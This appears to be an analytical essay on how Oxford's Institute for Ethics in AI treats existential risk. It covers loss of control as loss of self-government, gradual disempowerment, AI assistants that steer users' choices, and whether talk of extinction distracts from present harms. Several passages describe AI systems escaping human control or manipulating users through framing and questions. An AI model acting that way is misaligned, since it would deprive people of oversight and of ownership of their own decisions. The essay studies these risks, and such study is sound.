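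Even a small probability of catastrophe can exceed the risk that regulators normally tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would kill everyone in a given year, each person would face ten times that risk, which regulators would not normally let a chemical plant impose on its neighbours. However, a court would have no reliable way to establish the probability. Engineers can estimate the danger from a chemical plant partly from past accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI that escapes human control, and experts disagree enormously about how likely this is.

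Human rights law is hard to apply to people not yet born, because they can't bring a case and nobody knows who they will be. Türk says that AI safety includes protecting future generations, but when he objects that people will live with decisions they had no say in, he means those now entering adulthood. Lawyers can treat extinction as the killing of everyone now alive, which would be the worst imaginable violation of the right to life, but they have no obvious way to add the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards, which is central to longtermism.

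Human rights law also relies on someone obeying the court. A judge can order a company to withdraw a program that discriminates and to compensate the victims, but such an order is useless if nobody can stop the program, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Even for ordinary harms, Shany thinks enforcement through individual victims is largely ineffective against AI, because the damage is scattered and hard to see. So for the worst risks, rights can only help in advance, as a reason for governments to inspect systems and halt dangerous projects while they still can. Türk's emphasis on the duties of host states is also sensible, because people in Nairobi would find it very hard to make an American court protect them from a laboratory in California.

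### Losing control as losing self-government

The values behind the right to a human decision also support an argument about loss of control that doesn't depend on machines killing anyone.

1. People are entitled to govern themselves, so it is wrong to rule them without giving them a say, even if the results are good.
2. To govern themselves, people must be able to reverse decisions, for instance by voting out a government, repealing a law or winning an appeal.
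3. If people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they depend on, they can't reverse what those systems do.
4. Past tyrants relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and they eventually died. Advanced AI systems might not need human helpers and might not die.
5. So loss of control could end self-government everywhere and for good.

If this is right, losing control of AI would be the gravest loss of self-government in history, and it would count as an existential risk even if everyone survived.

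Step 4 is the most doubtful. AI systems currently need people to build their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres. As long as this continues, people could in principle refuse to do that work. The argument also shows only how bad loss of control would be, not how likely it is.

Human control isn't enough for self-government either. If five executives kept perfect control of a superintelligent system, everyone else could be just as powerless as if the system itself ruled. Reducing the danger of losing control of AI can also increase the danger of concentrated power, and vice versa. Moving all advanced AI into a single secure government laboratory might make a dangerous system easier to stop, but it would also give that government extraordinary power over everyone else. The institute's concern with who decides is useful here because people who think mainly about keeping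 machines under control can forget to ask who controls them.

No one at the institute appears to have published this argument in full. Ober and Tasioulas came close when they wrote that AI may endanger collective self-government, but they treated AI escaping control as a separate and overrated worry. Shany warns that people are losing their ability to understand a world run by opaque systems, and that this harms democracy, but his remedy is greater transparency. Stuart Russell, whom the Accelerator Fellowship Programme now lists as a senior fellow, usually starts from people's preferences rather than their right to govern themselves. The argument would suit Tasioulas well because he already accepts its first premise, and it would let him take loss of control seriously without adopting the utilitarian ethics he rejects.

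## Human agency and gradual loss of control

People could also lose control of their lives by asking an AI assistant what to do, finding that it is usually right, and asking again the next day. This could happen even if no machine escapes and no court hands over its decisions. Philipp Koralus, who directs the institute's Human-Centered AI Lab, sees this as the central problem with AI. Three months before he published his argument, researchers on existential risk published a similar one, in which humanity permanently loses its influence even though nobody set out to take it away.

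### The lab and its donor

Koralus, who has a doctorate in philosophy and neuroscience from Princeton, founded HAI Lab in 2024 and became Oxford's first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funds the lab, according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). The lab aims to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. It uses "human-centered" to mean that AI should enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. Several of its researchers are Cosmos fellows, including Joel Lehman, who used to work at OpenAI and lists AI safety as an interest.

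The Cosmos Institute set out its position in a launch post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear extinction from AI write. It placed itself between "existential pessimism", which wants to pause AI, and "accelerationism", some of whose supporters treat humans as a stepping stone to something else. It called a pause unwise and, in an open society, impossible, and asked readers to imagine that humanity had paused before Darwin or Einstein. Its own programme is based on reason, decentralisation and human autonomy.

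The comparison with Darwin is weak, because people who want a pause want companies to stop training more powerful models, not to stop science. One reader fairly objected that an earlier Cosmos essay had ignored the actual reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. The essay had attacked a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but the reader had met nobody in the field who put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent. Cosmos describes the two camps largely by their moods, and falling halfway between them doesn't make a position more likely to be true.

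These are the donor's views, but they have a lot in common with the lab's. The lab lists reason, agency, autonomy and decentralisation in its mission. Cosmos warned in 2024 that AI could become an "autocomplete for life", and Koralus used the same phrase in a 2025 paper whose first footnote cites an interview with McCord. Cosmos may simply have chosen a philosopher who already agreed with it.

### Why help is dangerous and refusing it is too

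Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is the ability to find effective means to your ends, and autonomy is ownership of your own judgements. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People face more choices, with higher stakes, than they can handle unaided, and AI will add to them.
2. People who refuse AI's help will become less effective, especially if they compete with others who accept it, so they lose agency.
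3. People who accept help from a system that frames their choices around someone else's priorities lose autonomy.
4. An outside intelligence can change what a person thinks and leave the judgement hers, if it helps her answer questions by her own lights.
5. So developers should build assistants that support a person's own inquiry.

Koralus supports the third step with a critique of nudging, the policy of changing what people do without removing their options. For example, an employer can enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that they are inevitable, since every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that a frame nobody designed is different from one a planner built, just as the unplanned layout of many old cities is different from a planned one.

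His main objection is that a nudge depends on one planner's model of the world, which may go out of date, whereas prices and scientific knowledge come from huge numbers of people who try things, make mistakes and adjust. Default pensions tend to buy index funds, which is sensible today. But if AI companies that never sold shares to the public came to dominate the economy, millions of savers who had never had to think about their pensions would hold the wrong investments. An assistant that hides every option its model rates badly has the same fault on a larger scale, because its users never discover when the model is wrong.

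Sunstein hopes AI could fit nudges to individuals. This would fix a problem found in one study, where warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people who lacked self-control and a stronger one on people who didn't need them. Koralus answers that personalised nudges are harder to hold to account. If you see a warning and your neighbour doesn't, the two of you can't easily object to it together.

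Koralus also cites a study that, after correcting for publication bias, found no evidence that nudges work. If nudges are that weak, his fear of "soft totalitarianism" depends on AI being far more persuasive than they are. He has some evidence for this from an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the AI in that experiment moved people towards the truth, and Koralus counts the result as an encouraging sign.

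### The theory of questions

The fourth step rests on Koralus's erotetic theory of reason, from the Greek for "question", which he set out in his book *Reason and Inquiry* (2023). On this theory, people treat information as raising questions, and they go wrong when they stop at the first answer. Suppose you learn that either Ann is in the kitchen and the kettle is on, or Bob is in the garden and the radio is on. You then learn that Ann is in the kitchen. Is the kettle on? Many people say yes to puzzles like this, but it doesn't follow, because Bob may be in the garden with the radio on while Ann is in the kitchen with the kettle off. The first sentence raises the question of which situation is real, and learning where Ann is seems to settle it. People can catch the mistake by also asking whether Ann could be in the kitchen with the kettle off.

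Koralus says a judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions you considered. He thinks human reason aims at this only "weakly". We have to respond to good questions when they come up, but we needn't look for all of them, which would leave us unable to decide anything. A scientist can ignore the possibility that a demon is faking her results. Someone with a well-stocked fridge can eat whatever comes to hand because the choice would survive reflection, though it probably wouldn't if the fridge held only cake and champagne.

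Suppose Amina, a hospital nurse, asks an AI assistant whether to move to a staffing agency that pays £400 a month more. The assistant tells her that most nurses with her experience accept such offers, puts the extra pay at the top of the screen and drafts a letter of acceptance, which she sends. Everything it told her was true and she was free to refuse. But if anyone had asked her who would look after her son in August, she would have remembered that the agency can't guarantee time off and kept her hospital job.

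A different assistant asks Amina about August and about what she would do in a month without shifts. It also asks whether she would want the job if the pay were the same. She decides to stay. A nurse without children might answer the same questions and leave. Both decisions are in equilibrium, and each belongs to the person who made it, even though a machine supplied the questions. Koralus models this kind of assistant on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions in a subject but doesn't mind if they disagree with the tutor's conclusions.

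Questions can steer people too. An assistant paid by the agency could ask Amina only what she would do with the money and how she gets on with her manager. Koralus accepts this, and said in a January 2026 keynote (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2026) that the aim of a conversation, rather than any fixed sequence of questions, separates a philosopher from a sophist. The assistant itself therefore has to seek the truth, which requires some independence, and he asked whether AI might need its own autonomy to protect ours.

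That suggestion raises the problem of control again. Stuart Russell wants machines that defer to people because they are unsure what people want, whereas Koralus wants machines with views of their own. The two are compatible if machines are independent only in their beliefs, so that an assistant can tell you you're wrong and still let you switch it off. That limit is harder to maintain once the assistant also books, buys and negotiates for you. Users also can't easily tell a machine that seeks the truth from one that has learned to appear to.

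Koralus would also have people own their assistants, keep their data private, and use a marketplace to choose between sets of questions drawn from communities they trust. This would prevent one company from deciding what everybody thinks about. But many people would pay for an assistant that agrees with them, and conspiracy theorists could choose questions drawn from their own community. Social media companies also competed for users, and Koralus thinks this produced automated rhetoric.

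### What the lab has tested

The lab's published work since then has been about how language models reason. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philosophy to code* lists a 2025 data set, by Koralus, Vincent Wang-Maścianica and others, for checking whether models reason like people in both successes and failures. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) had already examined this in GPT-4. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a statistically significant correlation between a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and the errors that the erotetic theory predicts.

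This matters for Koralus's proposal because an assistant that makes the kettle mistake won't ask the question that would expose it. But the list includes no working assistant of the kind he describes, and no trial of whether one would leave people with better judgement. AI companies may not know whether their own assistants do this either. In a conversation at Oxford in May 2026, published by the Cosmos Institute, McCord asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the company's chatbot, Claude, makes people better thinkers when they aren't using it. Clark said Claude had interviewed 80,000 people about their hopes and fears, but that the company had not measured its effect on them.

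### Work, blame and apology

Koralus worries about judgement, and Tasioulas has a similar worry about work. He thinks the core value of work is achievement, meaning the use of our powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. In *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, Tasioulas (2024) describes two ways people could lose it. AI may take most of the jobs, or governments may protect the jobs and leave people doing work they know a machine could do as well and much faster. He compares the second case to the make-work of the Soviet Union. Either way, people lose the chance of "striving and succeeding", and he fears an "evaluative void".

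The second case is less convincing than the first. A nurse who comforts a patient has achieved something even if a robot was available, and people still cook for their friends although restaurants make better food. But it would be hard to spend forty hours a week on paperwork that a program could finish in a few hours.

Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, add that work teaches people about a world that resists them, which is close to Koralus's point about learning from mistakes. They propose giving workers a say in how employers use AI, as German workers have through their representatives on company boards. That might work well for now, but employers listen to workers partly because they need them, and workers whom AI could quickly replace would have little bargaining power.

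David Storrs-Fox, a research fellow at the institute, studies groups that contain both people and AI agents. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* starts from the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing of the risk. Storrs-Fox asks who we should hold responsible when a mixed group does something comparable. For example, two doctors and six AI agents might run a hospital's blood supply, and the agents might approve a bad batch while the doctors are looking at something else. The doctors could plead that they couldn't check everything, and the agents would not care if anyone shamed or sacked them. As such groups replace more of their human members, fewer people remain who might feel guilty, resign or warn a newspaper.

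Harcourt instead asks what only humans can do. In the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, he objects that the term "artificial intelligence" presupposes that people and machines share a single characteristic. The Institute for Ethics in AI's page on his research area, *AI and humanity*, asks whether a machine can really apologise, commiserate or even tell somebody something, if telling is partly a relationship between people, like shaking hands. In *Beyond Regulation*, Harcourt also suggests that how we picture our own capacities may affect whether AI develops humanely.

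If an apology has to come from someone who can take responsibility, a hospital can't leave it to a chatbot and would still need some of the doctors in the example. But a capacity that is unique to humans can still disappear from ordinary life. A company will replace the people who answer complaints if its customers put up with the machine, whether or not the machine is sorry. Harcourt's question helps identify what we would lose, but it gives employers no reason to keep it.

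### Losing influence without an enemy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn worries of this kind into an argument about existential risk:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI that does this work better and more cheaply will remove the need for people.
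4. Economies, cultures and states will then drift away from what people want, and AI will pursue whatever they reward more effectively than people did.
5. Each failure makes the others harder to correct, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the most original. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses need people to make things and to buy them. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as obedient soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less attentive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that rely on taxes from AI companies and have automated police that never refuse an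 order.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford food. A basic income would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them, although its government still relies partly on taxing wages. People would also own the AI companies, at least at first, so a few rich shareholders might end up with power rather than humanity losing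 it altogether. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners who check their machines' decisions will lose to owners who don't. That is plausible for share trading but less plausible for decisions about going to war.

### Where the two arguments agree and part

Koralus, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes people giving up control in small, sensible steps because anyone who refuses falls behind. Neither argument requires a hostile machine or a sudden jump in ability. Both also imply that alignment in the usual sense is not enough, since people could lose control even if every assistant did exactly what its user asked.

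Koralus thinks people lose ownership of their own judgements, while Kulveit and colleagues think humanity loses influence over the institutions it lives under. Amina could think for herself all her life and still have no influence if no employer needed her work and no government needed her taxes. Even the best philosophical assistant wouldn't change that. But Koralus better understands the case where AI changes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues face the same difficulty there as Russell, because they judge a society by whether it gives people what they want.

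Koralus treats the loss as avoidable and never calls it permanent. He warns that AI could shape even our decisions about whether to keep using it, but he sees no reason in principle why better design shouldn't solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", because people would need the influence they had lost to win it back. They add that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

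Neither Koralus's argument nor Tasioulas's argument about work depends on AGI. Koralus quotes an estimate that social media recommender systems already steer about 14 billion hours of human attention a day, and Tasioulas's argument requires only enough narrow systems to cover most jobs. The early stages of gradual disempowerment could also happen without AGI, but the final stage requires AI that can replace people in nearly all mental work, which is AGI or something very close to it. So someone who shares Tasioulas's doubts about AGI can accept the institute's worry but reject the conclusion that the risk is existential.

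The sharpest conflict is over the remedy. Koralus trusts decentralised competition, citing markets and science as proof of what it can do. Kulveit and colleagues think competition displaces people, and that markets have served people only because people did the work and the buying. If they are right, a marketplace of excellent assistants could speed up this displacement, since each buyer would become more effective by delegating a little more to them. Koralus would need to explain why decentralised systems would keep serving people who were no longer necessary to them.

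His paper doesn't cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, and nobody on the institute's staff appears to have published a comparison of the two. Clark has come closest on the institute's premises, as an outside speaker who gave the lab's annual lecture on the day of his conversation with McCord. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said that "machines that we only lightly control" would increasingly determine the environment we live in. He expected that if AI began to improve itself, a machine economy could separate from the human one, and said one could describe plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026) describes the lecture as a reflection on mental autonomy and human sovereignty, and doesn't mention extinction.

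## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

While he directed the institute, John Tasioulas accused the AI industry of using remote dangers to draw attention away from what its products already do. He thought a company got less scrutiny when its co-founder said that AI might kill everyone, as Jack Clark did. His accusation is the most direct objection to talk of existential risk that a director of the institute has made.

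### What Tasioulas told the Greek Herald

In *Greek Australian philosopher John Tasioulas on Artificial Intelligence and ethics*, an interview by Ilias Karagiannis for The Greek Herald, Tasioulas said the greatest danger of AI was that democratic decisions would not steer it towards the common good, and that it would instead enrich large companies or help governments tighten authoritarian control. He feared that the tech industry dominated public discussion. He said the industry was "strongly resistant to regulation" and often tried to divert attention from AI's present benefits and harms to "highly speculative scenarios of existential risk" based on the future emergence of AGI.

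He also criticised journalists. He wanted them to report that AI depends on data from people who have no real alternative to the platforms that harvest it, and that AI is a tool for surveillance and for replacing workers in return for small gains in productivity. He said they too often give in to clickbait about an imminent "robot apocalypse", which distracts the public from these issues.

Although Tasioulas treated existential risk from AGI as a diversion, in the same interview he took some catastrophic risks very seriously. He called global regulation "vitally necessary", partly because of "the acute risk of a disastrous AI arms race" between the United States and China. He thought restricting military AI was a high priority, because autonomous weapons can make terrible errors that no human would make. He admitted that an AI treaty would be much harder to verify than a nuclear one, that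 relations between the two countries were bad, and that the West had lost much of its authority on international law because of the Iraq War. But he pointed out that John F. Kennedy had negotiated a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, against the wishes of his military.

The interview probably dates from the second half of 2023, because he hoped to hold a conference in Athens "next summer" and the conference took place in June 2024. Public alarm about AI was high. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. Tasioulas, Thomaz and colleagues assessed it in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the magazine Science in Parliament.

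The same month, Oxford held a panel titled *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?* Nigel Shadbolt introduced it and Alex Connock of the business school chaired it. The panellists were Tasioulas, his colleague Caroline Green, the political scientist Helen Margetts and Jakob Foerster from the engineering department. The university's notice doesn't include what they said, so the panel shows only that two of the institute's staff were willing to debate the question in public.

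### The argument in premises

Many critics made the same complaint that year. An editorial in the journal Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it from articles and interviews. Tasioulas's version goes roughly like this:

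1. Scenarios in which AGI destroys humanity are highly speculative.
2. The public, the press and legislators have limited attention, so the time they give to these scenarios comes out of the time they would give to AI's present effects.
3. AI companies gain from this shift, because they face less pressure over what they sell now, and so they encourage it.
4. Present harms therefore get less attention and weaker regulation than they otherwise would.
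5. So people should give the scenarios much less prominence.

The third step is less important than it looks. Present harms could lose out if attention is scarce, even if every company were sincere, and a company that tried to distract people would fail if there were enough attention for both. The first step matters more, because if extinction were likely, it would make sense to shift attention to it from almost anything else.

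### What "speculative" rules out

People call a danger speculative because nobody has seen it happen or because they think it improbable. Human extinction must be speculative in the first sense, because there can't be a record of past human extinctions. Tasioulas's argument also requires him to show that extinction is improbable, or at least that the reasons for expecting it are bad.

He has some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophe. This is a fair warning about the literature, but weak arguments for existential risk don't show that the risk isn't real.

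The arms race that Tasioulas fears is also speculative in the first sense, because no AI race between great powers has yet ended in disaster. He thinks one might because of how rival states tend to behave and what happened with nuclear weapons. Stuart Russell's fear of losing control also rests on reasoning about incentives and on small-scale examples. Tasioulas may think the arms-race reasoning is better, and it does have historical precedent, but he then has to compare the two arguments, not just call one of them speculative.

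The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), answers the Nature editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he isn't a neutral judge, but engineers who design dams and aircraft follow much the same principle. The principle still leaves room for Tasioulas's view, because it doesn't determine how much newspaper coverage a danger deserves.

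Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the scenarios for a different reason. In March 2023 she gave a seminar at the institute on the narrow, human-centred picture of intelligence that she thinks underlies stories of AI risk. She told New Humanist (2024) that the media and the industry often present AI as a strange new mind that will soon surpass or threaten us, and that none of this is true. She sees AI systems as mathematical mirrors of human minds.

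In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes a public exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns about losing control to "superhuman" AI. She asked him how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could count as superhuman merely because it solved problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and Vallor objects that this treats a person as a bundle of tasks. OpenAI narrows the idea further by defining AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", which excludes activities such as playing with your child.

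Vallor points out that nobody calls cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman, though both are faster than any human being. Something can still be dangerous without being superhuman, and Vallor largely allows for this. She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, but says he could argue this without the word "superhuman".

She is more convincing about how the word affects people who hear it every day. If they come to think of intelligence as output per hour, they may start to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines and accept schools and jobs that treat them that way. This is a present harm, and she blames both people who sell AI and people who fear it. It gives Bengio a reason to choose his words more carefully, but he can do that and still talk about extinction.

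### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the AI safety side, explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) why the second premise could fail. If newspapers had a fixed amount of space for AI, each story about extinction would replace a story about another AI topic. But alarm about extinction might make editors more interested in AI as a whole. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year about AI, 10 of them about extinction. If it then runs 40 about extinction and the total stays at 100, its other AI stories fall from 90 to 60. If the total rises to 150, they increase to 110.

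Häggström cites two early attempts to test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Grunewald (2023) looked at several indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics after the open letters about AI risk in the spring of 2023, and found that both had grown substantially by the end of the year. This makes it hard to argue that AI ethics was deprived of either, but it doesn't establish that the letters helped, because ChatGPT had come out a few months before them and probably increased interest in everything to do with AI. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics.

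The argument predicts that concern about existential risk will draw resources away from work on present harms. At Oxford, resources moved in the opposite direction. Whatever the reasons for the closure, the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, closed while the Institute for Ethics in AI grew.

Attention is limited in some settings, since a two-day summit can cover only so many topics and a parliament can pass only so many laws in a session. The 2023 British summit concentrated on the most advanced systems. Swoboda and colleagues think this is normal for an international meeting, and compare it to climate summits that prioritize global warming over habitat loss. That comparison offers little reassurance to people who work on the issue given lower priority.

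Research choices can also conflict. Swoboda and colleagues admit that someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that useless. But many measures serve both purposes. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would help a patient misdiagnosed by a program, and would also help people notice a system slipping out of control.

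*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI may also make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods left a population unable to agree that a pandemic was under way, a virus that governments might have contained could spread much further. On this view, reducing misinformation may also reduce existential risk, even if AGI is never built.

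Häggström found that demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking up all the attention. There are exceptions, such as Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. He told the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that privacy, algorithmic bias and technological unemployment were "mundane issues" beside the bigger ones. Algorithmic bias is not mundane to a woman who loses her job because of it, so remarks like this make Tasioulas's resentment easy to understand.

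### What people thought after reading about extinction

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts the public comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

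They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

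The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
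| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. But the drop did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one drawn at random. Study 3's published figures imply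 a plausible range from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely, at least for Americans. Half of the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

Study 3 also found that people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally. Some may have given every serious harm a high score, and on a scale that stops at 10, they could then rate extinction only slightly above job losses.

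The same feature of the scales limits what the experiments can show about scarce attention, because someone can give both dangers a 9 but can't read two articles at once or give the same £20 to two charities. A single set of headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. And the participants were members of the public, whereas Tasioulas worries at least as much about who sets the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

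Tasioulas's complaint about journalists therefore looks weak. He said that stories of a robot apocalypse distract the public, which is close to the claim Hoes and Gilardi tested. His complaint about the industry needs different evidence.

### What companies gain

A company might want people to talk about extinction because such talk makes its product sound powerful, which may attract investors, and because it shifts discussion to systems that don't exist yet, which may delay rules for current ones.

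Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, since it impressed investors and frightened researchers. They find no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment.

Telling legislators that your product might kill everyone is a risky way to delay or avoid regulation. Industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played the dangers down. Former OpenAI employees alleged in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was trying to suppress such warnings, at least when it couldn't control what people said.

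Events in California that year also fit the argument badly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was the company executive who sounded most like Tasioulas. He said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. A company can avoid strict rules for its most powerful models by talking about present harms.

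A subtler version of the charge is that a company could support rules that apply only once AI reaches some future level of capability, and oppose any that would cost it money today. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this could happen but see little sign of it. Their evidence is mostly American and mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two professors at the separate Oxford Internet Institute, noted in *Expert Comment* in October that AI companies were still warning about the existential risks of their own technology. They argued that the public, which funds and fuels that technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. Demanding more seems a better response than suspicion, because it works whether or not the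 companies mean what they say.

Many people who fear extinction have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio and Russell made their careers in universities, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good raised the concern decades before any of today's AI companies existed. Academics have interests of their own, such as grants and reputation, and some rely on donors who made their fortunes in technology. But the Institute itself exists because of an investor's gift, so it cannot consistently treat funding as proof of insincerity. The companies' motives are a good reason to doubt what they say, including their assurances that the danger is under control, but have no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

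Tasioulas has a better case about who gets to speak. Nature also complained that talk of doomsday lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate decisions about AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives are prominent because they are already rich and powerful, and that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement too. They may be right about the cause, but that doesn't make the dominance acceptable. If existential risk is real, the people exposed to it have even more reason to want a say. Tasioulas could have demanded that citizens' assemblies and parliaments discuss extinction, instead of leaving the subject to the industry he distrusts.

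### Fear and the arms race

The Nature editorial adds that talk of all-powerful AI encourages governments to race for it. This is plausible, since a president convinced that AGI will decide who rules the world has a strong reason to get it first. Tasioulas didn't make this connection in the interview, but it would give him a more serious complaint than distraction, namely that exaggerating one danger might bring about another that he considers acute.

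His own example shows that fear can also help bring about agreement. Kennedy signed the test ban treaty in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the world close to nuclear war. Campaigners had also protested for years against radioactive fallout from the tests, which was getting into children's milk. Fear of annihilation and anger about a present harm both supported the treaty, and there is little sign that either distracted people from the other. Similarly, leaders who thought AI could end in disaster for both sides would have a reason to negotiate that they would lack if they saw it only as a profitable industry.

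Tasioulas began the interview by rejecting the idea that people can only prepare for an AI revolution as "passive spectators", because how AI develops is a matter of choice. People who want to pause the most advanced AI also believe this, but they disagree with him about which choice is most urgent.

### Harcourt and our own badness

The institute's tone has changed more than its priorities since Edward Harcourt took over in late 2025. In his March 2026 *Expert Comment*, he rejected the contrast between "big bad AI" and "good little us". He wrote that AI is only sometimes bad, and that where it is bad, "its badness is our badness". He described a notice he once saw on a railway station till that told staff to smile when they gave change. He thinks that if humans require each other to smile, we should not be surprised that we build chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved.

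Harcourt warned readers not to take this as an attack on "greedy producers", because consumers want such things too. Tasioulas had blamed the industry for steering the debate, while Harcourt thinks that blaming others is a way to avoid examining ourselves. In *Beyond Regulation*, which dates from after March 2024 and may predate his directorship, Harcourt calls the pursuit of profit a human value, though one in tension with others.

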